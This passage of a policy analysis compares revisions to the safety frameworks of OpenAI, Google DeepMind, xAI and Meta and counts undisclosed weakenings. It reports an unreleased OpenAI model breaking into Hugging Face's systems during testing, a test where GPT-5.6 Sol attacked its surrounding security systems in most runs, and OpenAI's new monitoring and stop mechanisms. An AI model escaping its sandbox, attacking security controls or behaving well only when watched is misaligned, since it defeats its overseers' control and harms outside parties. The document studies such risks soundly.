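| Proposals to change the framework | Must include evidence for and against | The Safety Advisory Group reviews them | No |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Lower priority | Yes |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision | OpenAI may adjust safeguards, on conditions | Yes |

OpenAI said that continuous red-teaming would replace the drills. Red-teaming tests a model's safeguards but doesn't give staff practice in responding to an emergency, as drills do, so it isn't an equivalent replacement.

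Stein-Perlman called the new rule on outside testing "weaker but more honest" because, by his account, OpenAI had ignored its old promise of audits. Outsiders do gain little from a promise that the company doesn't keep. But OpenAI could have said that it had not arranged the audits and explained why, as Anthropic did with its own lapses in October 2024. Instead, it dropped the promise without comment and avoided having to account for the failure.

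### When a rival is less careful

The new competitor clause covers the case where another developer builds or releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could" then adjust its own requirements in that area, but only after it has "rigorously" confirmed the facts. It must also meet three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
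- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's current one. It applies only once a rival has developed or released something dangerous without comparable protection, whereas Anthropic's duty to wait ends once Anthropic has no significant lead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, described the clause and its conditions openly. Stein-Perlman thought the clause was good on balance. He did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals, but he thought a public procedure might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate.

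The conditions could still allow a large reduction in safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any protection counts as "more protective". The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous, because one more poorly protected model adds less to the risk. Two companies with clauses like this could each lower their safeguards in response to the other, and each could truthfully say it had added little to the risk.

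OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released. A lax rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision, and OpenAI would not have to announce this as it would under the clause. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause, and the company did not cite it in its statements on Astra.

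### The footnote on fine-tuned and distilled models

Companies usually build new products from existing models. They may fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it), or quantize it (store its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run). A footnote in version 2 says that models made in these ways "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" if the original was below High, unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly.

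This rule is sensible for most distilled and quantized models, which are usually slightly less capable than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuning, which can make a model much better at a particular task. A company that skips the tests on a fine-tuned model may never find the evidence that would have required it to run them.

OpenAI changed a related rule on fine-tuning at the same time. The 2023 framework required OpenAI to test for dangerous abilities using versions of a model fine-tuned for the relevant misuse, to find the worst an attacker might achieve. In version 2, OpenAI still promises to approximate what a capable attacker could extract, but mentions fine-tuning only as something it might do before releasing a model's weights. This is probably because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model freely. But an attacker could also fine-tune a model whose weights OpenAI hasn't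 released, either by stealing the weights or, for some models, by using the fine-tuning service OpenAI offers customers.

OpenAI does not identify either change in its change log. It mentions "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, but does not indicate that it removed a requirement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly that the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. He was right about the text, but Stein-Perlman adds that OpenAI had not followed the old fine-tuning requirement, so its practice may have changed less than its promises.

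The footnote has mattered less as OpenAI's models have improved, because it exempts only models derived from a model below High. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the rules for a High model

The first of those was the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. For a model at High in cybersecurity, version 2 lists strong security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The last requirement covers the danger that the model might attack the company's systems or escape its controls on its own, without a malicious user.

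In its safety report on the model, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but later in the report it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. If the allegation is true, OpenAI also broke California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

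OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Stein-Perlman, who had no interest in excusing OpenAI, had pointed out the ambiguity ten months earlier. He noted that misalignment safeguards might be required only for models with long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". The ambiguity arises because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk from a model rated High in cybersecurity, but not when listing the safeguards such a model needs.

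Even so, the critics have the better reading. The list of safeguards contains no exception for models without long-range autonomy. An appendix does allow OpenAI to meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. This suggests that the requirement applies to every model at High in cybersecurity, and that a lack of autonomy is one way of satisfying it. OpenAI wrote the unclear passage and interpreted it in its own favour, but it is in a poor position to rely on a lack of autonomy because it cannot reliably test for it.

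The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a release, and the maximum penalty under the California law is $1 million per violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a similar complaint today would probably have to be based on that document.

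### The break-in at Hugging Face

While being tested for hacking ability in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

This was close to the danger that the disputed safeguards in version 2 were meant to address. OpenAI wrote there in 2025 that models might get past "sandboxing or monitoring services" and so undermine its ability to control every other risk. Its monitoring still had large gaps in 2026. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which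 a model used tools.

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then gradually restored the work under tighter isolation. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer.

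The new monitoring system uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

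OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra. It estimates that the monitoring needs extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. That is a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing than some headlines implied, but still a substantial amount for a safeguard that brings in no revenue.

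In the same weeks, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Disbanding the team would not have broken the framework, because OpenAI had dropped its promise to keep one from version 2 without listing the change. In 2023 it had promised a dedicated team with specific duties, including a monthly report to the company's leadership and board.

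On 18 August, OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and release. The press called this a rewrite. OpenAI gave two causes, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra, and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. This explanation is more specific than companies usually give for a revision, and the incident had exposed a gap. However, OpenAI promised a new text without publishing it with the announcement.

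### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI's concern about Astra had become public on 7 August. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's cyber abilities.

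Further tests removed most of the doubt. According to OpenAI, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It built another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. On a benchmark of 20 recent, serious vulnerabilities, it found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra its first Critical model and, in the same announcement, concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release.

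Version 2 contains several statements about what OpenAI would do at this point, and the company's actions match them unevenly.

Although the best-known promise is to "halt further development", OpenAI never stopped work on Astra altogether. Work that met the new requirements continued, as did smaller training runs under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

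OpenAI can defend this by pointing to the framework's wording. The duty to halt applies once a model has reached Critical, and until 1 September the company had said only that Astra might have reached it. The halt also ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, even if they are not yet in place, and OpenAI decides what counts as adequate. On this reading, a company that specifies adequate safeguards while tests are still under way may never have to halt.

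But elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI had set a broader rule that models "forecasted to reach" Critical also need additional safeguards during development, and that staff should treat them with extreme caution. The partial pause in August fits that rule reasonably well, because OpenAI tightened its controls before it was certain and stopped the work that did not meet them.

It is unclear how much of the delay the framework caused. Axios described the slowdown in August as something the framework required. But in its September account, OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, and it might well have paused after such an embarrassing breach even without a framework. The steps of 7 August are better evidence that the threshold mattered, because OpenAI tied them directly to the test results and Astra had played no part in the break-in.

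OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. The 2025 text contains example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to work out the requirements for Astra while developing it, and then judged its own work against them. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a commitment, so it did not strictly break a promise. The omission was still important because a standard written in advance would have given outsiders something to compare with what OpenAI did.

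In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. That doesn't mean one attack in twelve would succeed, because OpenAI has other defences, including filters outside the model and restrictions on who can use its strongest cyber abilities. But nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5 per cent is enough, because the framework requires only that the risk be "sufficiently" small. Stein-Perlman made the same objection to the framework in 2025.

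OpenAI based a misalignment test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. With production safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but Stein-Perlman had warned that behavioural tests cannot provide strong evidence against the possibility that a model behaves well only while being tested. As a further safeguard, OpenAI kept a monitor that can stop Astra in the middle of a task.

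OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work with Astra to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate efforts to fix vulnerabilities while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Because attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities, a stricter safeguard is not automatically safer in cybersecurity.

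### No third version by December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published, by early December 2026, the revision it had promised more than three months earlier. Version 2 also commits the company to review the framework at least once a year, but a private review that leads to no change would satisfy that commitment.

OpenAI has instead described its new practices in other documents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection, and stops the work automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work, a mechanism cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded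 assessments* describes how the company also opened its safeguards to four outside assessors in November.

These measures go well beyond anything in version 2 and are specific enough to check. But OpenAI did not present the November document as a new version of the framework, and the framework's rules for approving changes cover only the framework itself. So OpenAI could presumably alter the 35-second mechanism without going through the Safety Advisory Group. Until OpenAI writes these practices into the framework, outsiders have a good description of what the company does now, but they would have a weaker basis for objecting if it stopped.

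### A proposal for limits that every company would share

In late November, OpenAI turned to rules for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the correct token the probability *p*ᵢ at step *i*, then over a text of *N* tokens

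log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), where the last term is the one for step *N*.

A lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity, in natural logarithms, of about 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

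He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which companies would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble). He wants an industry standard to specify the first limit and the milestone companies must reach before crossing it.

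This would fix a weakness of existing frameworks, whose thresholds for biology or hacking cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. A general measure might give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models become more aware that they are being tested. That would make it riskier to rely on results like Astra's perfect score in the Hugging Face test.

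The measure also has problems. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a response on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Companies could largely correct for this by measuring prediction per character on the same text. A harder problem is that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, while companies also add much of its ability through reinforcement learning, which Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover.

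Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of OpenAI, thought perplexity was a good candidate for one such measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he also thanked the company for publishing its internal figures, even though this put it at a real disadvantage by letting competitors see where it stands.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, put the idea in more general terms on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and a rule that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the safeguards rule, which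 would constrain companies if someone set the thresholds and checked the safeguards. His criticism of the limits is fairer, because a limit that can evolve and has no stated value does not yet rule anything out.

The second principle also closely resembles what OpenAI already promises to do on its own at the Critical threshold. A shared rule would address the complaint that a company that stops alone falls behind. But while the industry has no such rule, the halt in version 2 is OpenAI's only commitment to stop. In February, Anthropic moved its strongest safeguards from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. OpenAI could do the same in version 3 by making its halt depend on an agreement with its rivals.

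## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, where revisions ran in different directions

Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up important promises while adding new duties, but the mix was different at three other leading companies. Google DeepMind mostly loosened its framework in September 2025 and mostly tightened it seven months later. Meta's second version is largely stricter than its first. xAI dropped several firm promises in August 2025 but set its first real numerical limits in the same version, then removed them in June 2026.

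### How Google DeepMind's thresholds lost their numbers

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table follows three provisions from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to version 3.0.

| Matter | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Could improve "the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X", for example | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | "Has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially from "historical rates" |
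| Safeguards not ready in time | Google "would put on hold" work on the model, or add protocols such as more precise tests | Google's response "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold |
| When Google tests | Aims to test at every sixfold increase in computing and every three months of fine-tuning | Intends to test "regularly" | Tests for the first outside release, and again if a later version is materially more capable |

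The figure "2x" was only an example, so removing it did not change the formal rule, but nothing else indicated how much acceleration Google would count as substantial. Google also replaced the fixed 2020 to 2024 baseline with "historical rates", which can rise as AI speeds up research.

The removal of the words "can or" may matter more. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it could accelerate AI development that much, but under version 3.0 it must already have done so, so the warning comes late. Google partly makes up for this elsewhere in version 3.0 by committing to determine whether a model "has met or will meet" a threshold. Anthropic's July 2026 wording is clearer on this point because it also counts expected acceleration.

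In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The change to the threshold for fully automated research best supports this claim. In version 2.0, a model met this threshold if it could automate "the AI R&D pipeline" at a competitive cost. In version 3.0, it must be able to do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost, so Google's staff can compare the model with real teams.

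In cybersecurity and biology, the new definitions are harder for an outsider to apply. One of the old cyber thresholds required a model to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by "an order of magnitude or more". The single new threshold requires "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The biological threshold has widened to cover help to attackers with medium as well as low resources, but Google measures that help in "reference scenarios" that it does not set out in the framework.

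Google's staff have the scenarios and may well find the new definitions sharper, but readers outside the company have less information than before. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's scores for defining its thresholds and the level of risk it would tolerate.

Flynn and colleagues did not mention that Google had also removed the passage on pausing work. If a model has reached a threshold, Google still cannot release it to outside users until the company finds its safety case adequate. But further development now depends only on how well Google secures the model's weights, and it can meet that condition by matching the security others give similar models.

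The announcement also did not mention Google's internal councils. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three that might approve the company's response when a model set off an early warning. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would also periodically review how the company was applying the framework. Version 3.0 names none of them and refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". That phrase applies to the review of safety cases, for which version 2.0 had not named a body either. Version 3.0 drops the step in which a council approved the response to an early warning, so the new phrase is not quite the replacement that Stelling and colleagues call it.

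The councils may still exist and do the same work, but Google could now give that work to a more junior or more commercial group without revising the framework.

### Comparing a new model with what rivals have released

In version 3.0, Google also added a provision that lets it consider other companies' publicly available models when it judges whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough for release. Google reasons that if those models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", releasing its own probably adds little risk.

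If a rival has released a weakly filtered model that can help a novice make a pathogen, someone planning an attack could use that model, so holding back a better-protected one from Google would prevent little harm. This argument is sound for a single release, but it has the same problem as OpenAI's competitor clause, since the total risk can keep growing if every company relies on it. Several imperfectly protected models also give an attacker more chances than a single model would.

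The provision fits poorly with Google's thresholds, which measure how much help a model gives compared with a world without generative AI. Google can therefore find a model dangerous by that fixed baseline but still release it because it makes little difference compared with other models available at the time.

Google applies the comparison to release decisions only for misuse risks. For models that reach its AI research thresholds, the listed factors do not include rivals' models, though Google can still consider them when deciding how well to protect the weights. Google does not have to announce that it has relied on the comparison. In this respect, the provision is closer to the "baseline risk" that OpenAI considers in ordinary release decisions than to OpenAI's formal competitor clause, which requires a public acknowledgement.

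Stelling and colleagues write that version 2.0 "contained no such provision". That is right about release decisions, but Google DeepMind had already warned in version 2.0 that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This warning arguably gave the company more room to back out, because it covered the whole framework. Google deleted it in version 3.0. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of version 2.0, explains the reasoning behind the warning by describing security as a "collective-action problem", in which one developer's precautions do much less good if the others do not take them. That reasoning supports common rules more strongly than it supports letting each company relax its own.

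### Version 3.1 and its earlier warnings

Google changed direction in April 2026, when it added Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1. These are a lower tier of thresholds for harm that would be "significant" but not "severe". One level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control".

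Google described the second danger in almost the same words in version 3.0, but in a section it called "illustrative only". It said then that monitoring of such a model "may be applied". Google now says it "will carry out periodic" assessments of the risk once a model reaches this level, and that further safeguards "will be applied" if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. The change from "may" to "will" moves the wording from the third level of Zhu's scale to the first.

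Google also raised the security it recommends for models at its misuse thresholds, from Security Level 2, a standard developed by RAND, to a new "Security Level 2+". The additions are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, and may include background checks, teams dedicated to insider risk and round-the-clock incident response. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had narrowed the group of insiders it promised to defend against. But Google's level is still a recommendation, and the company can accept less if it judges its existing security adequate.

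A smaller edit also made the text stricter. In version 3.0, Google would accept the risk from a dangerous model "if, for example," it had met certain conditions on safeguards and security. Google removed "for example" in version 3.1, so the conditions now define an acceptable risk rather than illustrate one.

Google published a change log with six items, which leaves out some changes in the other direction:

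- Google had promised in version 3.0 that the framework "will be updated" at least once a year. Now it "will be reviewed".
- Google dropped its higher threshold for deceptive reasoning, which covered models that could undermine human control even under monitoring. Little was lost in practice, because Google had listed only "future work" as the response.
- When a model sets off an alert but Google considers it still far from the danger, the response may now include moving the alert threshold.
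- Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold before it decides on specific safeguards.

The last of these departs from one of the framework's stated purposes, to prepare plans in advance. Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its upper safety levels.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, calls the version "a meaningful improvement", mainly because of its earlier thresholds and stronger security. The reviewer found the new governance section thin, since Google doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 3.1 strengthens the framework overall, but Google did not restore the figures, the named councils or the hold it had removed in September.

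### xAI's promises and its numbers

xAI (2025) called its first framework, from February 2025, a draft. It covered only "future models not currently in development", and its limits were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The company planned to publish an updated version within three months and took about six. Neither that version nor the next two came with an account of what had changed, so a reader has to compare the texts.

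| Matter | February 2025 | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of safeguards | "We will" test Grok's safeguards with internal and "qualified external red teams" | No such promise | No such promise |
| Imminent threat of serious harm | xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement | xAI "may notify" law enforcement, if it thinks this warranted | xAI "will" give authorities an incident report when the law requires one |
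| A system that makes catastrophe more likely | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily | Still "may" |
| Numerical limits for release | Placeholders | Two limits | None |

Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August versions of xAI's framework and lowered its scores for outside verification, outside audits, incident escalation and information sharing. They found that the August version mentions external red teams only in a sentence about who might see unredacted documents, and that this access was optional.

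They also write that xAI used "may" throughout the August version, which is an overstatement. In February, xAI had written that Grok "would apply heightened safeguards" to dangerous requests. In August, it wrote that its models "apply" them, and the framework covered models already in use. xAI probably used "would" in some places in February because the document was a draft about future systems. But that can't explain the changes in the table, because xAI could just as easily have changed "would notify" to "will notify".

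The clearest weakening is that xAI stopped promising that outsiders would test its safeguards. It still used outsiders, and in August xAI (2025) cited independent tests of its models' hacking ability and help from biosecurity experts in choosing which steps of weapon-making to block.

The August version also contained the first limits that someone could in principle check. It allowed xAI to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. It also set a very lenient limit on dishonesty, requiring the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

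The first limit measures refusals, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2023 method of grading models with their safeguards on. In February, xAI had also planned limits on tests of dangerous knowledge. Its example limit for one virology test was 15 per cent, which would have been demanding because the best models then scored 35.4 per cent. xAI had also written that safeguards were adequate "only if" a model's results fell within the limits, but in August it wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on the results.

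In December 2025, xAI (2025) declared its framework compliant with California's new frontier AI law and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. xAI also added a review of dangers such as "oversight evasion" before extensive internal use of a model, and periodic audits to enforce the framework. The auditors are the "risk owners", the staff already responsible for reducing each risk, so they would partly be checking their own work.

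In the fourth text, released in June, xAI (2026) rebuilt the framework around the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and wrote that it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if the risks are acceptable. This is the closest xAI has come to a pause commitment, and it is firmly worded. But the company also removed both numerical limits and now judges acceptability by "risk tiers" that the framework does not define. The promise therefore covers more than before, but outsiders would find it harder to show that xAI had broken it.

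Part of xAI's June 2026 revision does look like learning. In 2025, xAI had relied on its models' basic training to refuse cyberattack requests, because outside tests had found the models less capable than a human professional. In the revision, it acknowledged that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring as further protection. If-then commitments are supposed to work this way, with safeguards increasing as the danger does.

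### Meta's second version

Meta revised its framework on 8 April 2026 and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*. The most important addition is a requirement to publish a preparedness report for each major release. Each report must give the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision to release. Meta must also disclose known problems with its testing, including any sign that its training methods have made a model's reasoning harder to read.

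Meta added loss of control to the dangers it tracks and promised to review the framework at least once a year. It also promised to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave, including on honesty and accepting shutdown, and then to report how well the models match it. It will regularly assess the risk from models it uses internally, but will give authorities a summary only "as appropriate".

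Meta named its decision-makers while Google was removing the names of its councils. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, and either of them can approve it for deployment or demand more safeguards. This makes it clear whom to hold responsible, but it does not make the decision independent. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, describes the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, as leading the company's accelerating AI push. The person with the most authority over safety is therefore under the most pressure to release. Staff reports of non-compliance will go to the same two officials and an internal governance team.

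One of Meta's edits may weaken its framework. In version 1.1, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. The matching sentence in version 2 mentions only the measures. Meta may still be committed to the pause, because the measures could include it. Meta also writes in the new introduction that it would "deploy or develop" a dangerous model when safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated", which suggests that development would still have to wait for those safeguards.

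Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), presented the new version as "more rigorous", which is accurate on the whole. The company explained that more capable models need stronger protections, and that it had to test how they behave with greater autonomy. This reasonably explains the new work on loss of control, but not the edit to the sentence about stopping development, which Meta did not mention.

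Meta had long released the weights of many of its models. Once weights are public, the developer cannot monitor every user or withdraw the model. For Muse Spark, which it launched alongside the new framework, Meta describes automated monitoring of live traffic and protections built into its own products. A company can promise these safeguards when it runs its models itself, so a move away from open weights would make a stricter framework easier to keep. This is a plausible reason for the revision, but Meta did not give it, and there is little direct evidence for it. Meta also applies the same standards to open and closed models, and would update a preparedness report if a closed model later became open.

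### What might explain the differences

The revisions only loosely match the public scrutiny each company faced. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. The index came out after both companies' latest revisions, so it cannot have caused them, and it grades much more than frameworks. Meta's low place in the previous edition may have put some pressure on the company. But critics had also complained that xAI's promise of outside testing was missing, and xAI did not restore it.

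The evidence on safety staff comes almost entirely from Meta. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta rebuilt its AI organisation after the poor reception of its Llama 4 model. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, largely to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. People who test models would probably write a framework with detailed reporting rules, and Meta's new framework has them. But this is a single case, and the hiring was also part of Meta's effort to catch up with its rivals.

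That push also makes the revisions hard to explain by product strategy alone. Meta tightened most of its rules on the day it presented its safety report for a major new model, when a hurry to release might have led it to loosen them. Google's comparison with rivals' models does look like a concession to competition, because it makes some releases easier to justify. But Google also gave a safety argument for it, and added stricter rules a few months later under much the same competitive pressure.

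Legal exposure is the best-supported explanation for the changes, because xAI's own documents show it. The company took one definition of catastrophe from California's law and much of its June 2026 text from the European code. The GovAI reviewer also links Google's clearer account of its procedures in version 3.1 to the company's "regulatory obligations". The law therefore explains much of what companies added, such as regular assessments and a defined procedure for accepting risk.

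Regulation explains much less about why the three companies moved in different directions, since all of them are large developers facing similar rules. It may even have encouraged some of the vagueness. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and a breach is easier to prove if the company has published a limit of 1 in 20 than if it has promised to keep risk "acceptable". xAI removed its numbers after it had begun to write for regulators, which fits this explanation, but it has never given a reason and may simply have found the two tests out of date.

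## A count of the changes at twelve companies

Critics write about the revisions they notice, so the well-known cases can't show whether xAI's unexplained deletions are typical. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to find out by counting changes. Zhu followed each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and checked whether the company had told readers about any change. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, and companies clearly identified a little over a third of all their changes. The three-quarters figure leaves out everything the companies added, so it is weaker evidence of a general retreat than it sounds.

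### How Zhu traced the commitments

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve companies, along with nine companion documents and any statements the companies had made about each revision. Zhu compiled the list of versions from the companies' pages and the Internet Archive, and did not assume that a gap in the numbering meant a missing version.

Five of the twelve companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have never issued a second labelled version, so all the changes come from the other seven. Those seven made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them in full for the main count. Another five are Anthropic revisions with a redline, where by definition no change is silent. The other two are Anthropic's move from version 2.0 to 2.1 and Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0. Google softened its promise to pause work in its version 2.0, so the count leaves out at least one important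 weakening.

The resulting sheet has 710 entries. Most are commitments traced from an older version, and the rest are new. A change is material if it alters the strength or substance of a commitment, so renumbering a commitment or rewording it at the same strength doesn't count.

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's revision account and nothing else. There are three possible answers:

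- **Announced.** The reader learns that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta's change log states that its response to a model at the "high" threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** The reader learns that something changed in this area, but not what or which way. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence".
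- **Silent.** The reader learns nothing. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Only a discretionary clause on outside testing remains, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentions the change.

Zhu then calculates the share of silent changes in two ways. If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *P* are partly announced and *S* are silent, then

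strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate counts a vague mention of a change as silence, and the lenient rate counts it as an announcement. OpenAI's 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate is (10 + 14) / 42 = 0.57, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42 = 0.24. A reader who relied on OpenAI's change log would have known which way 18 commitments had moved and roughly where to look for another 14, but would have had no reason to look for the other 10.

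### What the companies changed and what they disclosed

Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight traced revisions that came with an account. Of these, 252 were silent on the strict reading (64 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69) and 118 on the lenient reading (30 per cent; 26 to 35).

In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or relocated.

| Revision | Company's account | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
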